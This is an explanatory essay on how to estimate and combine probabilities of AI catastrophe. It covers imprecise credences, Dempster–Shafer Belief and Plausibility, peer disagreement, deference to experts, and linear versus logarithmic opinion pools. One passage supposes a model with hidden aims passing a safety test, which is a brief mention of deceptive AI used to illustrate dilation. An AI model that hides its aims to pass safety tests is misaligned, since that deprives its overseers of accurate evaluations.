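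One response is that these people are making a mistake. Another is that a single probability can't represent what they believe about blue. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce hold that a person with evidence this unspecific should have an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities instead of one. In the urn, the credence in red is exactly 1/3, while the credence in blue includes every value from 0 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee. Each member has a complete and coherent set of exact probabilities, and the person believes only what all the members agree on.

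Someone with an imprecise credence of 1% to 19% refuses to say how likely each value in the range is, so the values can't be averaged into a single credence. An even chance that the risk is 1% or 19%, by contrast, averages to an ordinary credence of 10%.

Defenders of exact credences have other explanations for Ellsberg's result. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people have learned to distrust bets whose odds someone could have manipulated, and wrongly apply that habit to the urn. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than researchers usually assume. The result therefore doesn't prove that rational people need imprecise credences, but it does show that an exact credence leaves out how much evidence supports it.

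Ranges can also follow from exact probabilities. Suppose a person assigns a 60% probability to AI systems seeking power and 60% to governments failing to stop systems that try, but doesn't know how the two are related. The probability that both happen could be as low as 20%, if they overlap as little as possible, or as high as 60%, if they always occur together. Multiplying them to get 36% assumes that they are independent, which the person doesn't know, so the range represents the person's knowledge more accurately.

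### Elga's two bets

If a credence is a range, it is unclear which bets the person should accept. Elga takes someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 10% to 80% and who cares only about money. This person knows that they will be offered two bets, one right after the other:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. The person's range extends past both thresholds, so it seems reasonable for them to turn down A and then turn down B. But taking both would have won $5 whether or not it rained. Anyone with an exact credence would accept at least one of the bets. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact credences.

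Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. The person could bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%. They would then value a ticket at exactly $45 if it pays $100 when it rains. Elga doubts that anyone who thinks the evidence can't support an exact probability should think it supports an exact price. Alternatively, turning down A could commit the person to accepting B. Elga objects that once the person has turned down A, B's possible winnings and losses are the same as if A had never been offered, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat B differently.

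In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make sensible sequences of choices. Chandler shows that at least one version of the imprecise view satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some rules for choosing with ranges forbid turning down both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Bradley and Steele object that those rules lead to strange choices in other cases.

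The practical lesson of Elga's argument is to be consistent across decisions. A government that uses the low end of its range to reject a safety programme, and the high end to reject a profitable use of AI, could lose the benefits of both, even though accepting the two together would have left it better off whatever the true risk. The argument doesn't help anyone choose a p(doom), and Elga says explicitly that two people with the same evidence might reasonably hold different exact credences.

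### When learning widens a range

The philosopher Roger White raised a different problem, called dilation. In his example, a person knows nothing about a claim, so their credence in it covers everything from 0% to 100%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true paints over the markings on a fair coin so that the person can't tell which side is heads. The friend then writes "true" on one side and "false" on the other, putting the correct word on the heads side. Before the toss, the person's credence in heads is exactly 50%.

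The coin lands with "true" showing. It has landed heads only if the claim is true, so the person's credence in heads must now equal their credence in the claim, which is 0% to 100%. If "false" had been showing, heads would have required the claim to be false, and the credence in heads would still have been 0% to 100%. Either way, the person's exact credence in heads has become completely vague. White objects that a person who knows this will happen should already have the vague credence before looking.

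Defenders reply that the committee has done nothing wrong. Its members all start at 50% for heads, but they have different exact credences in the claim, so they have good reason to disagree after seeing the coin. The set of probabilities after seeing "true" also differs from the set after seeing "false", even though the range for heads is the same. The member who is 90% sure of the claim moves to 90% for heads in one case and 10% in the other.

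Something similar can happen with safety tests. Suppose a person gives a 50% chance that a model is aligned and is sure that an aligned model would pass a test, but has no idea how often a model with hidden aims would pass it. If the model passes, the person's credence that it is aligned goes from 50% to a range of 50% to 100%. The credence is now less precise, even though the result either left it unchanged or raised it.

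Dilation causes two problems. With exact credences, free information never makes a person expect to choose worse, but dilation weakens that guarantee. It also undermines the idea that a wide range means little evidence. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends using the width of a range to measure the weight of evidence in the philosopher Henry Kyburg's system. In White's example, however, the person gains evidence and the range widens. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also leave a wide range, even though they supplied plenty of evidence.

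### A range too wide to learn from

Someone whose credence in AI catastrophe was an imprecise 0% to 100% could not learn from evidence, though that range might seem to describe people who say that nobody has any idea how likely catastrophe is. Suppose they make ten independent discoveries, each three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Together, these multiply the odds of catastrophe by 59,049, which raises a credence of 1% to 99.8%. But the range also includes a credence of one in ten million, which rises only to 0.6%, and smaller credences that rise even less. Because there is no smallest credence above zero, the range would still be 0% to 100% after any number of such discoveries.

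A range of 1% to 40% doesn't have this problem. It becomes 3% to 67% after one discovery and lies entirely above 99% after ten.

The statistician Peter Walley accepted that someone who starts out completely ignorant will stay that way, but noted that evidence can change a range slightly narrower than 0% to 100%. Susanna Rinard argues that the full range is never a reasonable state of belief. Another proposal is to discard any probability function that made the evidence look extremely unlikely. But the problem may extend to narrower ranges. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that it is quite general for anyone who wants to include every probability function compatible with the evidence.

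Anyone who uses a narrower range has to justify its endpoints. A person who says 1% to 40% has excluded 0.5% and needs a reason for it. Evidence that is too thin to single out 10% may also be too thin to single out 1% as the lower limit. Choosing a range therefore still requires judgement, though ranges are useful for showing how the result of a calculation changes under different assumptions, as with Carlsmith's 1% to 40%.

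### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it. The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, or 17%. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. The gap between the two comes from the three unseen sides.

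For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there will not, and ignorance. The die would be written as [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the sum of the first and third.

Dempster–Shafer theory drops the ordinary probability rule that any belief not given to a claim must go to its negation. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. The testimony supports his guilt to a degree of 80%, but the other 20% isn't evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness might accuse a guilty man by luck.

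Lohn uses this to reinterpret the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which the worried group started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The worried group's view might be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both groups would then see the same tiny amount of evidence for a catastrophe, and would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the groups whether they thought this way, so Lohn doesn't claim that they did.

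### Combining two experts

Lohn next shows how to combine two experts, A and B, who give catastrophe 15% and 20%. If they are certain of everything else, their views are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying each part of A's view by each part of B's gives:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

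The experts agree in the cells for catastrophe (0.03) and no catastrophe (0.68). They contradict each other in the other two cells, which add up to a conflict of 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 0.042. No ignorance remains, so Plausibility is also 0.042. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

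The result also depends on what the analyst assumes about the rest of each expert's view:

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
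| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

So the same two statements, 15% and 20%, can produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Asking the experts directly for all three numbers would remove some of this freedom, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which AI experts mostly don't. They also give odd results when experts agree. If two experts both give [0.2, 0.8, 0], Dempster's rule lowers the Belief from 20% to 5.9%, in effect because it treats 50% as the neutral starting point and each 20% as fresh evidence against catastrophe. Yager's rule gives a conflict of 0.32 between the two experts, even though their views are identical. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling instead for experts who have read the same evidence.

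### Turning the three numbers back into a probability

People who have to compare costs and benefits will usually want a single probability in the end. In a footnote, Lohn calculates it by dividing the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties, leaving out ignorance:

p = C / (C + N)

For the die, this gives 1/3, the share of stars among the sides the person has seen. A common alternative splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The two methods can give very different answers:

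| View | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's formula | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 50% |
| [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 20% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Lohn uses the second and third rows to show that two experts who both say 25% might see the evidence very differently. But the 25% in the third row comes from less than half a percent of the expert's view. Raising the first number from 0.001 to 0.003 would double the probability to 50%. The problem is worse in the last row, where the expert has weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, but the formula gives a probability of 100%.

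The formula was known to have such problems. Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, call it the belief transformation and set it aside because it disregards ignorance and is undefined for someone completely ignorant. They prefer a method based on Plausibility, which gives 50% in the third row and 56% in the last.

Lohn's footnote adds that ignorance amounts to starting from a 50% probability. But someone who starts at 50% and then receives the evidence in the third row should stay at about 50%, and someone who starts at 1% should stay at about 1%. This follows from a method for treating such views as evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). The three numbers contain almost no evidence, so the probability has to come from the starting point.

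### Pearl's criticism

Pearl argues that Belief measures the probability that the evidence is enough to *prove* a claim, whereas people usually want to know the probability that the claim is true. For example, a technician should replace a part that is probably faulty, even if nobody can prove the fault.

He illustrates the difference with a sandwich. Mary has made either ham or turkey, Peter tosses a coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his Belief in winning is zero, because neither result of the toss guarantees that Peter is right. If Paul learns what is in the sandwich, his Belief rises to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey, because one result of the toss would now guarantee a win. Someone who acted on Belief could therefore pay to find out what is in the sandwich, although the answer makes no difference to their chance of winning.

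Pearl also shows that the gap between Belief and Plausibility can disappear while people are still ignorant. In his example, one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. A jailer tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows which he tends to choose. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility, even though the jailer's habits are still unknown.

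Lohn quotes a remark from one of Pearl's abstracts that belief functions offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence, Pearl writes that the available methods for combining evidence can't use this richness and that simpler methods challenge them. Pearl accepts that Belief is sometimes the right quantity. In *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (1999), he gives the example of a teacher who hates working on Tuesdays and wants to know the chance that the timetable will leave no alternative to working that day.

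Shafer (1992) uses a partly reliable witness as a main example in defending the theory. The example works best when people know how reliable the witness is. No expert on AI catastrophe has a track record that could show whether they are 30% or 80% reliable.

Lohn admits that the combination rules can produce strange and conflicting results, and that experts would still be putting numbers on something nobody can measure. Belief and Plausibility might also be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them. Lohn mainly wants to communicate risk better, and accepts that ordinary probability may turn out to be the best tool.

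Lohn's main recommendation is that policymakers should keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't. An expert who says 10% could answer in words, without any of this arithmetic, and say which discovery would change the number most. A policymaker would learn more from that than from a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

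## How far should a non-expert move towards experts who disagree?

A policymaker who asks several experts for a probability of AI catastrophe, and for their reasons, may hear anything from 0.1% to 50%. Most people can't settle the question themselves, so they have to decide how far to move their own estimate towards each answer. Philosophers have mainly studied a simpler case, in which two equally good judges see the same evidence and disagree.

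### When equals disagree

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) defines an epistemic peer on a question as someone you think is as likely as you to be wrong if the two of you disagree about it. Elga and David Christensen hold the equal weight view, on which you should trust a peer's judgement as much as your own when you disagree.

Elga's main argument uses horse races. Two friends with equally good eyesight watch a close finish, and each sees a different horse win. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% sure, each time they disagreed like this, that the other was mistaken. After twenty disagreements, this person could be about 95% sure of having been right more often, without learning the result of any race. Elga thinks it is absurd that anyone could discover they are the better judge this way.

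The main problem with the equal weight view is that it seems to make people give up almost every controversial opinion, since there are usually intelligent, well-informed people on the other side. Elga replies that real opponents are rarely peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Worried and sceptical AI researchers are in a similar position, because they also disagree about how quickly the world can change and whether greater intelligence brings power. On Elga's view, they needn't meet in the middle. He accepts that this also means people will defer most to those who already share their views on related questions.

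Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that many philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who believes it should become less confident in it.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose two people study evidence that supports a probability of 20%, and one says 20% while the other misreads it and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, and the same would be true if the evidence had supported 80%. The result can be worse when both people misread the evidence. If it supports 30% but they say 70% and 90%, they will settle on 80% and count that as reasonable.

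On Kelly's total evidence view, people should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that others read it differently. In the first case, both should end up between 20% and 50%. Other people's opinions matter even to someone who is right. Kelly describes a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom says it is flawed. The mathematician should become less confident, because people who make a mistake usually can't see it.

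That last point also causes the main problem for Kelly's view. The person who said 80% thinks they read the evidence correctly, so advice to stay closer to the correct reading doesn't help them. That advice works best when the evidence is as strong as a proof, and nobody has such strong evidence about AI catastrophe.

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance*, argues that the right response to disagreement depends on how confident you were entitled to be beforehand and on what you know about your own condition. Suppose you have eaten at the same restaurant for 15 years and a friend insists it is on a different street. You know you are not exhausted or affected by medication, but you can't be as sure about your friend. The best explanation is that something is wrong with your friend, so you can keep your belief.

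Besong argues in *Disagreeing with Confidence* that Lackey's view can excuse dogmatism. A teacher sees Tom, a student he knows well, steal a library book. A colleague then tells him that Tom had planned to be thousands of miles away that day and has an identical twin. On the most natural reading of Lackey's view, the teacher could ignore the colleague because he was entitled to be very confident and knows more about his own state of mind than about his colleague's. But he clearly should become less sure.

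Few people could use Lackey's view to dismiss disagreement about AI. It applies to beliefs as secure as knowing where a familiar restaurant is, whereas Joseph Carlsmith called his own 5% estimate "highly-unstable". So someone with an insecure p(doom) can't ignore an equally well-placed person who disagrees under any of the three views, although the views differ about how far people should move.

### Why laypeople are not peers

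A layperson and an AI researcher are not equally well placed to judge the risk of AI catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors that make someone more likely to answer a question correctly, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and freedom from bias. The researcher will usually have more evidence and knowledge and will have spent more time on the question, but may not be less biased.

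Elga extends his rule to unequal cases. Before thinking about the disputed question, people should estimate how likely it is that the other person would be right if the two disagreed, and then defer to that extent. He adopts his local weather forecaster's probability of rain, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

Many people dismiss warnings of extinction as absurd. Elga discusses when this is reasonable, using Christensen's example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. If you work out that each person owes $28 and a friend says $280, which seems absurd to you, you can reasonably trust your own answer. But if your friend finds $28 just as absurd, and each of you has been right in about half of your past disputes of this kind, you should think your friend is equally likely to be right.

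Someone who finds AI extinction absurd is closer to the second case than the first, because some researchers find complacency about it just as absurd. The diners can at least check the total on the bill, while a layperson has no such check on AI and also has to choose between experts who contradict each other.

### What a layperson can check

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

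Novices can judge some of an expert's arguments directly. For example, anyone can understand the claim that AI companies are racing each other and look for evidence of it. But few people can judge whether a training method would give a model hidden aims. Goldman calls claims that novices can't judge "esoteric", and thinks they make up much of a typical expert's case.

Other specialists can sometimes check claims that non-experts can't. In 1942, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and found that it could not. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* offers this as a model for AI researchers, since most people can't assess the most advanced AI and have to trust those who build it. But the physicists knew from theory what to calculate, and AI researchers have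 no such theory for superintelligence.

A novice can also judge how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves the best objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns, however, that fast, smooth answers may show only practice in debating. The comparison also requires hearing both sides. The audience's median estimate rose by a whole band at the Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That shows the case was persuasive, but not how well it would have held up against a good reply.

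Credentials don't separate the two sides. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research that led to modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Goldman treats a credential as a sign that established experts believe its holder has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. The Turing Award is good evidence that all three understand neural networks, but there is no established body of knowledge about human extinction from AI that a credential could certify.

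Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In his example, few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. People can learn to trust astronomers by watching such predictions come true. They can test forecasts of AI progress in the same way, and AI experts did better on those than superforecasters. But this doesn't work for forecasts of extinction, and in the 2022 tournament accuracy on short-range questions had no clear connection with views on long-run risk.

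### Who counts as an expert?

Goldman distinguishes two kinds of expert. One has mostly true beliefs about a field's main questions and can work out correct answers to new ones. The other knows the evidence, the arguments and what prominent researchers think of them, but may be wrong about the main questions. On AI catastrophe, people can identify only the second kind, because nobody knows which answers are true.

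Which experts a layperson should trust depends on which qualifications matter most. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, and in their latest large survey they gave a median of 10% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Superforecasters have proven skill at prediction, and they gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. The worried experts in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues had thought hard about the question and debated it at length, and they ended at 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. These estimates cover different events, but choosing to trust only one group still largely determines the layperson's answer.

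Expertise outside AI may matter too. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses a complaint by Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, that most worried insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect extinction to come. A machine-learning researcher, for example, may have no special insight into whether an engineered virus could kill everyone. That is a reason to consult virologists on that question, but it doesn't show that the insiders' estimates are too high, because a virologist might know just as little about what AI will be able to do.

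In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that experts deserve much deference on any uncertain question. He cites evidence that they share novices' biases and do little better than novices, or even than chance. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule for forecasting, since the experts in the 2022 tournament did far better than educated members of the public.

So a non-expert has good reasons to divide the question up. AI researchers are the best guides to how capable AI will become, and specialists in disease or war are the best guides to how a capable AI could kill people. Superforecasters may be the best at combining the answers. But no group has shown that it knows whether people could keep control of a superintelligence.

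### Ten experts and one source

*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions that more than 300 AI scientists signed a 2023 statement on the risks. How much a number like that should move a layperson depends on how the signatories reached their opinions.

An expert's warning is evidence, so it has a likelihood ratio. Suppose a research group publishes a report on AI that has a 60% chance of being alarming if a catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. Experts who read the report have a 90% chance of warning the public if it is alarming and a 10% chance if it is reassuring. Their own knowledge doesn't affect whether they give a warning.

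The chance that any one of these experts gives a warning is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

if a catastrophe is coming, and

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

if it isn't. One expert's warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 58/34, or about 1.7. If ten of them give a warning, the report was almost certainly alarming, but that is all the public has learned. An alarming report has a likelihood ratio of 60/30, or 2, so ten warnings count for little more than one.

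| Who gives a warning | Likelihood ratio | Probability of catastrophe for someone who began at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One expert who read the report | 1.7 | 8% |
| Ten experts who read the same report | 2 | 10% |
| Ten experts who read it and partly checked it | 6.5 | 25% |
| Ten experts, each as reliable as the first, with independent evidence | 209 | 92% |

In the third row, experts who read an alarming report still have a 90% chance of giving a warning if the danger is real, but only 80% if it isn't, because they sometimes notice a mistake. Even this modest checking more than triples the weight of ten warnings.

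Goldman proves that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. This holds however reliable the second expert is. A guru's followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they believe the same things, but a person who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. A small group whose members checked the evidence separately can therefore outweigh a much larger group whose members did not.

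Experts who think for themselves can still be influenced by the same sources. Kelly discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that, in his generation, nearly everyone who studied philosophy at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about language, while most who studied at Harvard rejected it. Both groups had heard the arguments, but each found its own teachers more persuasive. Many people who worry about AI have read the same few authors and work in the same few organizations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. The same is true of sceptics, who also repeat one another.

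### Who enters the field and who pays them

People choose what to study partly because of what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 people examine the arguments for AI catastrophe and 100 find them convincing. Half of those 100 go to work on AI safety, along with 2% of the other 900. The field will then have 50 convinced experts and 18 unconvinced ones, so 74% of its experts will be convinced by arguments that persuaded 10% of the people who examined them. If the arguments had convinced 300 people instead, the figure would be 91%. Tripling the number of people who find the arguments convincing would therefore change the balance of opinion in the field only modestly.

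Selection can also make a group too calm. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone is less likely to spend a career making it more capable, and may leave if they reach that view later. Each worried employee who resigns, as Jacob Coxon did, leaves the remaining staff slightly less worried on average. A layperson would learn more from people who took up the question before they had an opinion, or who changed their minds, than from the overall balance of opinion in either group.

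Money can bias experts too. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. The companies may have backed better drugs, but a reader should still treat a favourable study from a company as weaker evidence.

It isn't obvious whether financial incentives lead people to overstate or understate the danger of AI. Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people, extinction warnings may be partly a marketing strategy, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could end the world a story that the AI industry has imposed. AI safety organizations also find it easier to raise money when people are frightened. But AI companies could lose a great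 deal from strict regulation, which gives them a reason to play down the danger. Véliz adds that executives may overestimate how much their fortunes and bunkers protect them.

We can use likelihood ratios to allow for a known bias. Suppose a researcher's funding depends on alarm, so the researcher would give a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 70% of the time if it isn't. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 90/70, so it should multiply the odds of danger by only about 1.3. Reassurance from the same researcher has a ratio of 10/30, so it should cut the odds by two-thirds. An employee whose shares would lose value if the public became alarmed might give a warning 30% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. That employee's warning should triple the odds, and their reassurance should lower them by less than a quarter.

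When an expert has motives both to overstate and to understate the risk, as the head of an AI company does, a layperson can't tell which way to correct and should probably give the expert's view less weight. Marketing is a less convincing explanation for warnings from someone who resigns over the danger. Giving up a good job suggests that the person is sincere, though they can still be wrong.

### Deferring to the experts

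Some people conclude that they should give almost no weight to their own reading of the arguments, and instead try to believe whatever the relevant experts would conclude after considering everything, including each other's opinions. This approach is often called modest epistemology. The best argument for it is that a layperson who disagrees with people who know more and have thought about the question for longer is probably wrong.

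In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, Englander describes trying to put this into practice while doing doctoral research on how likely AI catastrophe is and how to measure the uncertainty. Englander gave two reasons for deferring. Many people who were at least as clever and knew more about the subject disagreed with whatever Englander currently thought, and Englander's opinion kept changing depending on what Englander had read most recently.

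Deferring to experts left Englander with very wide ranges. He put the probability of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years at 5% to 95%, and the probability that it would then cause a permanent catastrophe at 0.1% to 95%. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives an overall range of 0.005% to 90%.

It is hard for a non-expert to decide whom to defer to. AI safety researchers have studied the question most, but they chose the field because they were worried. AI researchers in general are a broader group, but Englander found that many of them dismissed arguments they had clearly not considered carefully. To exclude those people, a non-expert still has to use their own judgement about who has understood the arguments, which takes some of the expertise that non-experts lack.

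Among the things Englander would find persuasive is an expert with relevant knowledge who has carefully considered the other side and disagrees with close colleagues. Someone from Yudkowsky's own institute who agrees with Yudkowsky would not count for much. Englander would also be persuaded by an expert who concedes a point to the other side. Englander thought many sceptics had accepted a good deal of the worried side's case, and gave higher upper limits partly for that reason. Both preferences make sense in terms of likelihood ratios, because colleagues often agree whatever the truth is and people rarely concede a point to their opponents without a good reason.

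Modest epistemology also works less well as more people adopt it. If experts adjust their estimates towards each other's before publishing them, a layperson who counts those estimates is partly counting the same opinions twice. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%, whereas the figure Hinton has given governments is 10% over 20 years. The two figures may cover different periods, but the lower one may also allow for colleagues who disagree. A layperson who wants to combine experts' opinions should therefore ask each expert for the estimate they held before hearing from the others.

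### Judging the arguments directly

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend instead that people read both sides' arguments and judge them, and they treat the question of why experts disagree as an afterthought. The one conclusion they draw from the disagreement is that AI is an immature field. They suggest that nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be a catastrophe, whereas AI's most decorated researchers can't agree on whether their technology is dangerous.

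Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies "grow" their systems by training them and can make them more powerful without understanding how they work. If so, AI's immaturity as a field is less reassuring than it would be in most others, where poor understanding limits what people can build. Physicists who still argued about the nature of matter, for example, could not have built an atomic bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to physicists who set off ever larger explosions while still disagreeing about the basic principles.

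The field's immaturity is a good reason not to take comfort from experts' disagreement, but it is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Experts in an immature field would probably disagree with each other whether the real danger was 5% or 95%, so their disagreement barely favors either figure (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and say that people have to evaluate the arguments to find out who is right.

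Timothy Gowers's essay of October 2026 gives an example of following this advice. Gowers had joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be. He knew many very intelligent people were more worried than he was, and that he had thought about the question much less than about climate change. He took this as a reason to study the arguments, without adopting anyone's probability estimate.

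Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers. The first is the arguments that occur to people immediately, the second is the common replies to them, the third is the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he argued with Yudkowsky for three hours, mainly claiming that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks he made little more than first-layer arguments, which people who had studied the subject had answered long before. Laypeople can test themselves the same way. If they can't say how an informed person on the other side would reply to them, their own judgement doesn't yet deserve much weight, whether they dismiss the danger or are convinced of it.

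Gowers also admits he had avoided the subject because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face without trying to prevent extinction if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of it within five years. Goldman's question about interests therefore applies to readers as well as experts, since even an experienced mathematician with time to read may find it easier to believe whatever lets life go on as before.

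Richard Hanania, a political commentator, considered the same problem in September 2026. Hanania generally trusts experts when they agree, but concludes from surveys of AI researchers that the field "can't agree on anything". In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave a probability of 1% or less for extinction or extreme disempowerment, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the essay and used it to advertise for engineers.)

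The researchers agree on more than Hanania suggests. About three-quarters of them gave a probability of at least 1%, and about three-quarters gave no more than 25%. They are only one group that a layperson might consult, but anyone who says 0.001% or 99% disagrees with most of them and needs a good reason to think they all erred in the same direction.

Deference, like doubt about an argument, matters most for extreme estimates. If a layperson's own reading suggests a risk of 0.01%, but they accept a one-in-five chance that the researchers' median of 10% is the better estimate, they should move to about 2%. With the same one-in-five chance, someone who began at 5% would move only to 6%. Someone whose estimate is in the middle of the experts' range will probably gain more from reading the arguments than from deciding exactly how much to defer.

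## Is averaging conflicting expert probabilities sound?

People who defer to several experts still need a rule for combining conflicting answers into one number. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptical group ended with a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group ended with 20%. Two common ways of averaging these figures are the arithmetic mean, which gives about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 1.7%.

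### Three kinds of average

Statisticians call a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one an opinion pool. The linear pool is the ordinary average:

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 = 10.06%

The weights can be unequal, as long as they add up to 1.

The logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities and then rescales them so that they add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. With two people, that means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. A probability of 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, and 20% is odds of 0.25, so the pooled odds are

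√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173

which is a probability of about 1.7%.

The median is the middle answer. With two answers, it is halfway between them, so here it equals the linear pool. If a third expert said 5%, the median would be 5%, the linear pool 8.4% and the logarithmic pool 2.4%.

The linear and logarithmic pools respond very differently when one group changes its answer:

| Sceptics | Worried group | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
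|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.06% | 1.7% |
| 0.0012% | 20% | 10.00% | 0.17% |
| 0.12% | 40% | 20.06% | 2.8% |
| 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The highest estimates mostly determine the linear pool. The sceptics contribute only 0.06 percentage points to the 10.06%, so dividing their probability by a hundred would barely change the result. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, so the same change would divide the pooled odds by ten.

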